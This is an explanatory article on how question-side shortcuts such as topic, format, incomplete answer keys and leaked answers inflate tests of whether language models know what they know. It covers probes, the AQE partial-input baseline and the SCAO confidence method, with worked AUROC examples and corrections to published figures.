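# Question-side shortcuts in tests of whether language models know what they know

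## How a question can reveal whether a model will answer it correctly

A question-side shortcut is a property of a question, such as its topic, format or length, that predicts whether a model will answer correctly without giving any information about the model's state. Such shortcuts complicate research on self-knowledge, meaning whether a model's internal activity or stated confidence reflects what the model does and does not know. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, tend to produce a plausible answer whether or not they have stored the relevant fact, and researchers call a plausible wrong answer a hallucination. If a signal showed in advance that the fact was missing, software could use it to make the model decline or to send the question to a search engine.

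To look for such a signal, researchers take a measurement from the model and check whether it predicts which questions the model gets right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to output a probability they called P(IK), for "I know". They described P(IK) as being about the model itself, because different models know the answers to different questions. But many questions are hard across models, so a measurement that reflected only a question's difficulty would also predict which answers were right.

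### How researchers build the test

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the test on six open models. Their main dataset was 60,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia. The target model, the one whose answers are scored, processed each question, and the researchers saved its hidden states at the question's last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) before it answered. A hidden state is the list of numbers, or activations, that a model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 entries. The model then answered, and the researchers gave the question a correctness label of 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't.

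One answer is weak evidence that a model knows something, but many experiments use only one. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each question and counted a fact as known only when at least 75% of them were correct.

The last step is to train a predictor of the label. A predictor that takes hidden states as its input is a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the method as training a classifier to predict some property from a model's representations; the model itself stays as it was. The probe in *No Answer Needed* is about as simple as a probe can be. Average the hidden states of all the questions the model got right, average those of all the questions it got wrong, and call the difference between the two averages *w*. A new question with hidden state *h* then gets the score

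score(*h*) = (*h* − *m*) · *w* / ‖*w*‖

where *m* is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score means that the hidden state lies towards the "right" side. The researchers then score questions that played no part in the training.

Besides hidden states, a test can use the model's confidence score, which is the probability the model assigns to the token it is about to produce. This score is a single number, while a hidden state consists of thousands. A test can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

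Researchers mostly grade the predictor by its AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. On TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.804, while the model's own stated percentages reached 0.502, about the same as guessing. Uneven question difficulty can inflate the AUROC, but an imbalance between right and wrong answers cannot, because a predictor that gives every question the same score gets 0.5 however often the model is right.

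### Before the answer or after it

Hallucination prediction means predicting the correctness label before the model has answered, while hallucination detection also uses the answer. Detection therefore has more information for catching errors in practice. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes with a simple score computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, the simple score did better, at 0.752 versus 0.671 for the probes.

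Detection is the worse test of self-knowledge, though. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out that a detector can use the question and the answer as well as the model's internal state, and that judging whether an answer fits a question is closer to reading comprehension than to introspection. An experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) supports this. Probes on the models' hidden states seemed to predict which of their written conclusions were correct, but ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted this better. For a model with four billion parameters, under strict grading, the text features scored 0.947 and the probes 0.818. Most of the failures were fragments or half-finished conclusions, which could be recognized from the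 text alone.

A probe that predicts correctness before the model answers can't use the answer, but it can still use information about the question. In the same work, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and prompt length, predicted correctness better than every probe at the position just before the answer when both the measures and the probes had to transfer to new material.

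### Question-side and model-side information

Seo and colleagues write θ for the target model, *x* for the question, and *s* for whatever researchers read from θ after it has processed *x*. A predictor φ takes *s* and outputs a guess at the correctness label *k*. The state *s* holds two kinds of information:

*s* = *s*_Q ∪ *s*_M

The question part, *s*_Q, is what any competent reader could take from the question: that it concerns history, that it offers two options, that it is long. The model part, *s*_M, is specific to this model, such as whether it has stored the fact. Self-awareness, in their definition, is prediction from *s*_M alone. What researchers actually measure is the performance of φ(*s*_Q, *s*_M), and nothing in the training gives φ a reason to prefer the model part. It will pick up whatever predicts *k*. (To estimate how much of the score comes from the question part, Seo and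 colleagues use a small outside text encoder.)

Even crude properties of a question can help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tries to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted this with an AUROC of 0.657, and a probe on the model's hidden states reached 0.881. As a control, the paper also tests a version of the probe on hidden states after subtracting whatever prompt length linearly predicts in them. This controls for length but not for other properties of the programming task.

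The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in the notation. Obscurity is difficult to classify, because whether a model has stored an obscure fact is a fact about that model, yet most models lack most obscure facts. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They found that a list of the facts one model did not know could be used to predict what a model from another family did not know, with a precision of 0.76 to 0.99. Much of that precision comes from the base rate, since every model missed between 67% and 93% of the facts in each language, and the list beat a blanket guess of "unknown" by only 4 to 22 percentage points. Still, to that extent a researcher could predict one model's failures without looking inside it, so this information belongs on the question side even though it is true of the model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) uses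 the term "privileged knowledge" for the remaining information, which a model's own states would hold and an outside observer could not get from the question.

### A worked example with two topics

Seo and colleagues imagine a model that has trained heavily on science and little on history, but knows about Abraham Lincoln. To use invented numbers, suppose the model answers 90 of 100 science questions and 30 of 100 history questions correctly. A predictor that receives only the topic gives every science question the same high score and every history question the same low one. The model has 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one.

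| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | History | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 0.656 | Correct |
| Science | Science | 90 × 10 = 900 | 0.094 | Tie |
| History | History | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 0.219 | Tie |
| History | Science | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0.031 | Wrong |

The ties make up 0.3125 of the pairs and count half, so the AUROC is 0.656 + 0.156, or 0.81. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached about the same AUROC on TriviaQA. This similarity is not evidence of what that probe was using, but it shows that an AUROC of this size cannot by itself establish what a probe is using.

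The topic predictor gives every history question the same low score, whether it is about Lincoln or an obscure medieval treaty. It therefore can't separate the 30 history questions the model can answer from the rest. Among history questions alone, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5.

The predictor has learned that this particular model is weak in history. On a second model with the opposite strengths, the same scores would give an AUROC of 0.19. But the predictor learned about the weakness from the labels and used nothing from the model's state. A teacher with a mark book can predict a pupil's results in the same way, and just as accurately if the pupil has no sense of what he knows.

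Real probes probably use both kinds of information. Suppose a probe still ranks every science question above every history question, but also has some skill within each topic, with an AUROC of *a* there. Its overall AUROC is then 0.656 + 0.3125*a*. If *a* = 0.7, a modest ability to tell known facts from unknown ones, the overall score is 0.875, six points above the score from topic alone. Perfect ranking within both topics would raise it to 0.97. Because a probe can score high from topic alone, without any self-knowledge, a fair amount of self-knowledge may add only a few points.

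### New topics and introspection

The distinction matters most when a deployed detector meets new topics, because a shortcut learned on one set of topics may be useless on another. Seo and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts from 31 domains. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.888 on new prompts from the 15 domains used in training, and 0.703 on prompts from the other 16. A topic shortcut would produce a drop like that, but so could other problems, such as ordinary overfitting.

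Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues make a more informative comparison. They trained a second predictor on the text of the question alone, which an OpenAI embedding model had converted into a list of numbers. On TriviaQA, the dataset both predictors were trained on, the text predictor beat the probe for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.852 to 0.804. The probe did better on questions about the birth years of notable people, 0.722 to 0.630, and on questions about which country a city is in, 0.732 to 0.663. They conclude that the hidden states contain a signal of the model's competence that the wording of the question does not.

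That may be right, but the hidden state could also encode general properties of the question, such as how famous a person is, in a form that carries over better to new datasets. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B, another of the researchers' models, got right, those with the highest probe scores included Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's. Anyone could guess that a language model would know those without looking inside it. The signal was also weak on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.534.

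The same ambiguity affects claims about introspection, the idea that a model has some special access to its own states. If it does, predictions that draw on those states should be more accurate than predictions made from the question alone. In the science and history example, a probe that scored 0.81 would be no evidence of such access, because the topic label alone also scores 0.81.

### Readable information and used information

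Even if a probe did recover purely model-side information from the hidden state, this would not show that the model uses it. Belinkov counts this among the main limitations of probing, since researchers train the probe in a separate step, without regard to the model's own task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, had shown that language-processing networks can encode properties their task does not require. In some synthetic tests, the networks encoded properties that the experimenters had added to the data as random noise.

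Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and observing the model's behaviour, a technique known as activation steering. Roy and colleagues added the direction their probe had found to the hidden states of seven models, at six strengths each, and no wrong answer became right. They suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that a push at a single layer and position may be too crude. A simpler explanation is that a signal that a fact is missing does not contain the fact, so strengthening or weakening it would be unlikely to supply the answer.

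Abstention is a fairer test, since a model that uses its confidence should decline more often when that confidence drops. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They computed the average difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, then added this vector to the model's hidden states or subtracted it. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest push towards high confidence. The effect is large, but they defined confidence here as the gap between the model's best answer and the abstain option, so the vector may partly push the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

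A model can also use a signal that has nothing to do with self-knowledge. If it declined every history question because of the topic, steering could show that this signal drove its behaviour, even though the model would be declining questions about Lincoln that it could have answered. Kumaran and colleagues checked for a similar shortcut in OpenAI's GPT-4o by comparing how strongly abstention was predicted by the model's confidence, the question's difficulty, and ten numbers summarising the question's meaning. Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as difficulty or any one of the ten numbers, although ten numbers may be too coarse a summary to capture all the information in a question that a model could use as a shortcut.

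## Benchmarks whose questions give away the label

Shortcuts usually get into a test through its dataset. Researchers pool many types of questions and grade the answers automatically, so the share of answers marked correct varies by question type. Seo and colleagues found several such patterns in the datasets behind published results on hallucination prediction, and they expect that others remain undiscovered.

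### Incomplete answer keys

ParaRel contains the question "What field does Daniel Bernoulli work in?", and its answer key accepts only "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is right but gets a correctness label of 0. If many questions about people's fields have this flaw, a predictor can learn to expect a label of 0 whenever a question asks about someone's field. The predictor would then be anticipating grading errors, and completing the answer key would lower its score even though the model had not changed.

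A more extreme example comes from SimpleQuestions, another trivia dataset, where the only accepted answer to "What is a TV action show?" is *Genji Tsushin Agedama*. Llama 3 8B got 19% of that dataset right, but some of the answers marked wrong were presumably fine. Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions written by crowd workers, avoids the problem by adding constraints. One question asks for the director of *Goodfellas* who also attended New York University's film school, which leaves only one possible answer.

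Underspecified questions are common even in standard datasets. A classifier in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) flagged 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, the highest share among the four datasets tested. Such questions often have more acceptable answers than their writers thought of, so their answer keys may be incomplete.

### Topic and format

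Llama 3 8B answered 54% of the ParaRel questions correctly overall, but its success rate within individual domains was skewed towards 0 or 1. If the success rate were 90% in half of the domains and 10% in the other half, a topic predictor like the one in the science and history example would have an AUROC of 0.90. Incomplete answer keys make the skew harder to interpret, since a low rate can mean that the model knows little about the domain or that the key leaves out good answers.

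The format of a question can matter as much as its topic. Seo and colleagues report these success rates for Llama 3 8B on Mintaka:

| Type of answer | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 72.8% |
| Text | 63.2% |
| Date | 59.7% |
| Named entity | 55.1% |
| Number | 40.1% |

In a test with equal numbers of yes/no and numerical questions, a predictor that recognised only the format would have an AUROC of 0.67 at these success rates. Much of the advantage of yes/no questions comes from lucky guesses. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a success rate of 72.8% means that it knew the answer to only about 46% of the yes/no questions, a smaller share than for questions about named entities.

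HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts, probably has the same bias, but the published rates by question type are unreliable. Seo and colleagues give 68.3% for questions that chain two facts and 84.8% for questions that compare two things. The overall rate must lie between these, but they report it as 32.7% in one place and 42.3% in another. Comparison questions may still have the higher rate, since the overall rate falls to 29.1% when they are left out.

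RAGTruth, a set of responses that models wrote from documents supplied in the prompt, has a clearer format shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, noticed that RAGTruth's three tasks have very different error rates. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama 2 7B's responses when it had to turn structured data into prose, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. The structured data is in JSON, an easily recognised format. A rule that flagged every JSON prompt and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA, a well-known probe from 2023.

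The more elaborate detector ReDeEP did slightly better on the pooled data, at 0.732. But within the tasks it scored 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summaries and, for structured data, 0.395, which is worse than guessing. Most of its overall score therefore seems to come from telling the tasks apart. These results are for detection, where the response is available, but the JSON rule needs only the prompt, so the same shortcut would work for prediction.

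### Dates and complexity

Some datasets that researchers grade against a fixed answer key include questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?" and "When did the most recent pandemic occur?" Language models are bad at keeping track of the current date, so they tend to get such questions wrong. A predictor can learn to associate phrases like "how old" and "most recent" with wrong answers. It would then correctly predict that a model would get the Obama question wrong, even if the model had stored his date of birth.

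Complexity is a similar cue. One HotpotQA question asks for the government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A model has to identify the actress (Shirley Temple) before it can find the position, and it can fail at either step. A predictor could simply expect failure on questions that need more steps. Seo and colleagues think this shortcut is rare within a single dataset, because its questions tend to be about equally complex. That may be true of trivia, but it looks too optimistic for reasoning problems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measures such as the number of premises predicted correctness on new material better than probes did.

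Removing the known shortcuts by hand helps only partly. Seo and colleagues dropped the yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka, then trained on books, films, music and sport and tested on the remaining topics. A small text encoder with no access to Llama still predicted better than chance whether Llama's answers were correct.

### Questions that nobody can answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) built SelfAware, an influential test of self-knowledge that includes questions with no definite answer. They collected 2,858 candidates for these from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. Some are about open scientific problems ("Are we alone in the universe?"), the future, personal taste or philosophy. A few are math problems with too many unknowns, such as how long John's money will last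 if he spends "3 or 5 dollar a week". The researchers added 2,337 answerable questions from existing datasets, choosing the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones.

A model does well on SelfAware if it expresses uncertainty about the unanswerable questions and not about the answerable ones. Yin and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model flagged with the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable. GPT-4, the best model they tested, reached 75.5%, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%.

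Seo and colleagues regard SelfAware as a test of reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge, because a person could sort its questions correctly by reading them carefully, without consulting their own memory. For example, SelfAware labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for any model or person, however much they know about mountains. In Seo and colleagues' notation, the label depends only on *s*_Q.

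The objection seems right, and the answerable half of the dataset makes the problem worse. Yin and colleagues assumed that models would know these answers because they are on Wikipedia, but GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of the questions correctly. Some of the failures may be due to grading, which required the response to contain the reference answer. Even so, a model would have lost points for admitting that it didn't know the other answers, but not for giving confident wrong ones.

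Results from a second dataset of this kind also support the objection. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, had crowd workers write 3,437 questions without definite answers, such as "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", and matched them with a similar number of answerable ones. Training on the dataset raised the F1 of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, slightly above GPT-4's 0.762. The same training also raised its F1 on SelfAware from 0.469 to 0.739. But the training labels were the same for every model, so they taught this one to recognise a type of question and answer it with uncertainty, and could not have taught it which facts it lacked.

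That is still useful to learn. Someone who asks "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" is better off with an expression of uncertainty than a confident prediction, whether the model bases its response on the question or on an examination of itself. SelfAware is therefore a reasonable measure of when models abstain, and *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses it this way, reporting how often a model refuses the unanswerable questions. That rate is easy to inflate on its own, since a model that refused every question would score 100%.

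### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

More recent work tries to separate flaws in the question from gaps in the model's knowledge, partly because both can make a model's answers vary. In the AmbigQA dataset, the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" has two accepted answers, "anagram" and "dyslexia". A model that knows both may switch between them, and a method that treats variation as a sign of error would then wrongly expect a mistake.

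Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to correct for this. One of their measures, semantic entropy, is how widely a model's sampled answers are spread across different meanings. For "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where 256 and 21 are both acceptable, a predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 73.8%. Adding an estimate of the question's ambiguity lowered this to 0.0%. For the number of lines in a sonnet, which has only one right answer, the corrected predictor also put the chance of an error low, at 1.2%.

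The correction also improved the aggregate score, though perhaps not for the intended reason. On TriviaQA with Qwen3 14B, it raised the semantic-entropy predictor's score from 0.641 to 0.761, where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect choice of which answers to withhold. Yet the ambiguity estimate was poor at identifying ambiguous questions, with an AUROC of only 0.62, and replacing it with the actual ambiguity labels gave a score of only 0.671. The estimate probably contains information besides ambiguity that helps predict errors.

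Ambiguity can also be a shortcut. The same researchers used a small set of yes/no questions drawn from fact-checking sources, including "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" Where the evidence conflicts, the key accepts both "yes" and "no", so a model is almost always marked correct. Llama 3.1 8B got all of the contested questions right and 16.7% of the others, which works out to 82 of 82 and 3 of 18 in the 100-question test set. A predictor that used only whether a question was contested would predict the model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.98.

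In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the model answer a question, declare it flawed, or declare it sound but beyond the model's abilities. They point out that earlier datasets gave every model the same labels. In their benchmark, UA-Bench, the label for a sound question depends on the model. If a model fails to answer the question, the correct response for that model is to say that the question is beyond its abilities. The flawed questions are SelfAware's unanswerable ones and mathematics problems that lack a necessary condition.

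The 18 models tested were mostly better at identifying flawed questions than at identifying questions beyond their own abilities. On knowledge questions, Qwen3 8B had an F1 of 69.8% for flawed questions and 4.0% for questions beyond its abilities, while Gemini 3 Flash had 72.0% and 29.0%. One question asks which phrase an editor removed from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it often responded that the question was vague.

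However, the F1 for admitting limits covers only the flawed questions and the sound questions that the model failed, not the ones it got right. A model that called every flawed question flawed and every sound question too hard would score 100% on both measures without answering anything. Ren and colleagues report accuracy separately, which would reveal such a model's failure to answer, but a high F1 alone doesn't show that a model can tell the sound questions it can answer from those it can't. The flawed and sound questions also come from different datasets, so differences in style could help a model separate them.

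### Answers hidden in the input

Hallucination detectors face a further problem because they read an answer as well as a question. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets and found that in four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions), the researcher's prompt already contains both the correct answer and a hallucinated one. A probe can then score well by picking up differences between the two texts, regardless of what the model knows.

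This leak lies in the whole input, so a predictor that saw only the question could not use it. A dataset without the leak can still have all the question-side shortcuts. *PARALLAX* is therefore mainly evidence about detection. It matters for self-knowledge because researchers have often treated success at detection as a sign that a model knows when it is wrong.

To measure the leak, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used a text-similarity baseline that has no access to the model's hidden states or probabilities. It represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and calculates the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer:

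*s* = cos(tfidf(*r*_hal), tfidf(*r*_ref))

The baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, which reads how hidden states change between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval. Its score fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

The baseline's formula, as printed, gives one number for each pair of answers, so it is unclear how it ranks the right answer against the wrong one. It also uses the reference answer, which a detector would not have in practice. But the leak in HaluEval is real, because it also appears in a test that needs no reference answer. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a classifier given only which words an answer contained separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.966. People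 had written the correct answers and a language model the incorrect ones, which were 11.6 tokens longer on average. Choosing the shorter answer identified the correct one 95.9% of the time.

Some cues of this kind remain even when the model writes its own answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' incorrect answers also tend to be longer, and that length alone often identifies them as well as more sophisticated detectors do.

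Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets, though not in every combination. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. The other 11 models got a handful of methods on two datasets. Here are some of the results for the main model:

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity baseline | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |
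| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| INSIDE | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of the leak. The last four methods in the table, which do not learn from labelled examples of right and wrong responses, mostly stayed near chance. Two of these, INSIDE and SelfCheckGPT, look for disagreement among several sampled responses. DRIFT and SAPLMA, which do learn from labelled examples, still worked on HaluBench but not on RAGTruth. Both averaged 0.879 on HaluBench across the 12 models.

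The summary in *PARALLAX* makes the results look somewhat closer to chance than its tables do. It describes MIND and HaloScope as near chance on HaluBench, where they scored 0.67. It also gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth, but one that measures how much a model's activations vary across ten responses scored 0.78, and another scored 0.39.

HaluBench also supports the positive result less strongly than it first appears to. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say that text similarity is at chance on freely generated responses, yet it scored 0.77 on HaluBench. This is likely in part because HaluBench combines several datasets. According to *Token-Guard* (2026), they include HaluEval, which has the worst leak, as well as RAGTruth and collections of financial and medical questions. DRIFT and SAPLMA beat the text baseline by about 0.14, so they probably detect something beyond the wording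 of the answers, but it could still come from the questions. If the source datasets differ in how often their responses are wrong, a probe could score higher by recognising the source, as the JSON rule does on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not run a question-only baseline to check for this.

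## Estimating the question's share with an outside text encoder

A question-only baseline uses only the question, and nothing from the target model, to predict whether that model will answer correctly. If it does well, the dataset contains question-side shortcuts, even if nobody has identified them.

The idea of testing a system on only part of its input is older than research on hallucinations. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer should depend on both sentences, so a system that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a hypothesis-only system that did better than this on six of ten datasets.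 On SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always picking the most common label. On another dataset it beat the best published result. Crowd workers had written a hypothesis for each label in SNLI, and their choice of words seems to have made the labels predictable.

This kind of test is called a partial-input baseline because it hides part of the input. For hallucination prediction, Seo and colleagues built one that hides the target model. They use it to estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the question, and call this estimate the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE).

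### How to calculate AQE

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the usual test with a probe on the target model's hidden states, and record its AUROC. Seo and colleagues mainly used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, and their probe is a small neural network with three layers.
2. Run the same questions through a separate text encoder, which turns each question into a list of numbers. They chose sBERT, which has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than the target model.
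3. Train a second probe of the same design on sBERT's output. The labels are still the target model's.
4. The second probe's AUROC is the AQE. Subtract it from the first probe's AUROC, and the remainder is the estimated contribution of model-side information.

In the notation of Seo and colleagues, A is the performance measure, here AUROC. To separate the question part of the hidden state from the model part, they assume that the two contributions add up:

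A(φ(*s*_Q, *s*_M)) ≈ A(φ(*s*_Q)) + A(φ(*s*_M))

The model part's contribution is then the whole score minus the question part's. But nobody can feed a probe the question part alone, because it is mixed into the same activations as everything else. They therefore replace it with sBERT's output *s*′, read by the second probe φ′:

A(φ(*s*_Q)) ≈ A(φ′(*s*′)) = AQE

Putting the two together gives the estimate:

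A(φ(*s*_M)) ≈ A(φ(*s*)) − AQE

The replacement assumes that sBERT picks up roughly the same information about the question as the target model does. Seo and colleagues think this is true of simple information, such as the topic. It also assumes that sBERT has too little knowledge to reveal what the target model knows. If sBERT's output reflected whether sBERT had stored a fact, and Llama tended to lack the same facts, the second probe could use this overlap and the AQE would be too high. Seo and colleagues expect a model this small to know very little, and what it does know to be unrelated to what Llama knows.

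### What the encoder could predict

AQE was well above 0.5 on every dataset that Seo and colleagues tried. It was 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.701 on HotpotQA, 0.684 on HaluEval, 0.681 on SimpleQuestions and 0.667 on Mintaka. They also built Explain, a dataset of questions with long answers, where each prompt asks for an explanation of a subject from Mintaka, such as Winston Churchill or *A Game of Thrones*. AQE on Explain was 0.694.

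They also report AQE as an accuracy, the percentage of labels that the second probe predicted correctly. They argue that it captures more than an imbalance between right and wrong answers because it exceeds the share of questions that Llama answered correctly. But it should be compared with the share of the more common label, which is "wrong" on four of the six datasets. On Explain, the second probe's accuracy was 65.7%, while always predicting "wrong" would have scored 68.4%. AUROC doesn't have this problem, so it is the better measure here.

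The effect is strongest on ParaRel. The probe on Llama's hidden states reached 0.8876 and the probe on sBERT's output reached 0.8261, leaving a remainder of 0.0615. Guessing yields 0.5, so the hidden-state probe's advantage over guessing is 0.3876 and the sBERT probe's is 0.3261, or 84% as large. With Llama 3 70B as the target model, it is 90% as large.

Seo and colleagues then removed some of the known shortcuts and measured again. They dropped comparison questions from HotpotQA, which either are yes/no questions or offer two options, and yes/no and numerical questions from Mintaka. For ParaRel, Mintaka and Explain, they also tested the probes on domains that were absent from the training data. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with the remainders recalculated from the AUROCs:

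| Dataset | Version | Probe | AQE | Remainder | Share of advantage matched by encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.8876 | 0.8261 | 0.0615 | 84% |
| ParaRel | New domains | 0.7034 | 0.5755 | 0.1279 | 37% |
| HotpotQA | Original | 0.8058 | 0.7014 | 0.1044 | 66% |
| HotpotQA | No comparison questions | 0.7317 | 0.5537 | 0.1780 | 23% |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.7709 | 0.6667 | 0.1042 | 62% |
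| Mintaka | No yes/no or numerical questions | 0.7570 | 0.6406 | 0.1164 | 55% |
| Mintaka | The same, with new domains | 0.7279 | 0.6162 | 0.1117 | 51% |
| Explain | Original | 0.8468 | 0.6940 | 0.1528 | 56% |
| Explain | New domains | 0.6855 | 0.6189 | 0.0666 | 64% |

AQE fell every time. It fell most on ParaRel, by 25 points, and the encoder lost 15 points on HotpotQA when comparison questions were removed. On Mintaka the two changes together lowered AQE by only five points, so most of what sBERT could use there did not depend on the question format or on a rule tied to particular domains.

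### Mistakes in the published remainders

Two of the remainders above differ from those Seo and colleagues printed. For the original Mintaka, the correct remainder is 10.42 points (77.09 minus 66.67), but they give 8.54, which results from subtracting 68.55, the encoder's accuracy on HaluEval. For the original HotpotQA, the correct remainder is 10.44, but they give 12.21, which results from subtracting 68.37, the encoder's AUROC on HaluEval. Some of their other entries are off by exactly one point. For example, they give 2.90 for the 70B model on ParaRel, where the remainder should be 3.90.

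Their main finding still holds after these corrections. On the original datasets, an encoder with no information about Llama still achieves 56% to 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing.

Seo and colleagues also claim that the remainder is smallest on the original datasets and grows once the shortcuts are removed, which they take as a sign that the probe relies more on model-side information. The corrected figures support this growth on ParaRel and HotpotQA. On Mintaka the remainder rises by only about one point, and with 2,152 test questions, sampling error alone is about one point for each AUROC. On Explain the remainder falls by more than half. Seo and colleagues notice this fall and conclude that hidden-state probes generalise poorly to long answers, but they still state the claim for refined datasets in general.

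On HotpotQA without comparison questions, the probe beat the encoder by 17.80 points of AUROC but only 0.28 points of accuracy, even though Seo and colleagues say the two measures show similar trends. Llama got about 71% of these questions wrong by their count, so a predictor could reach about 71% accuracy by always predicting failure, which leaves less room for a better predictor to improve on that score.

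### Asking for a one-word answer

Seo and colleagues also tried to measure model-side information more directly by using the model's confidence score. They reasoned that a single number is too compressed to hold much information about the question.

The ordinary score has a drawback, though, because the probability of the first word often reflects grammar more than knowledge. When asked to explain the novel *Breaking Dawn*, Llama tends to begin by repeating the title, and it gives that opening a high probability whether or not it knows the book. Seo and colleagues' method, Semantic Compression by Answering in One word (SCAO), adds an instruction to answer in only one word. Llama's most likely first token then becomes "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the series the novel belongs to. Seo and colleagues report that the most likely first token repeated part of the subject's name for 84.5% of the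 Explain prompts under ordinary prompting and 12.1% under the one-word instruction, though their table reverses the two figures.

The score uses only the first token because later tokens can be easy to predict even in a wrong answer. In one example, Llama has to explain Obama and the answer is "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The token probabilities are close to zero up to "Harry Potter", then rise to nearly the maximum because the start of the title makes the rest predictable. SCAO averages the probabilities of the *n* most likely candidates for the first token, and the researchers choose *n* using the training data.

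Here is how it compared with ordinary confidence and with the hidden-state probe for Llama 3 8B:

| Test | Ordinary confidence | SCAO | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.710 | 0.692 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.595 | 0.731 | 0.703 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.749 | 0.777 | 0.806 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.732 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.649 | 0.721 | 0.771 |
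| Mintaka, both changes | 0.692 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
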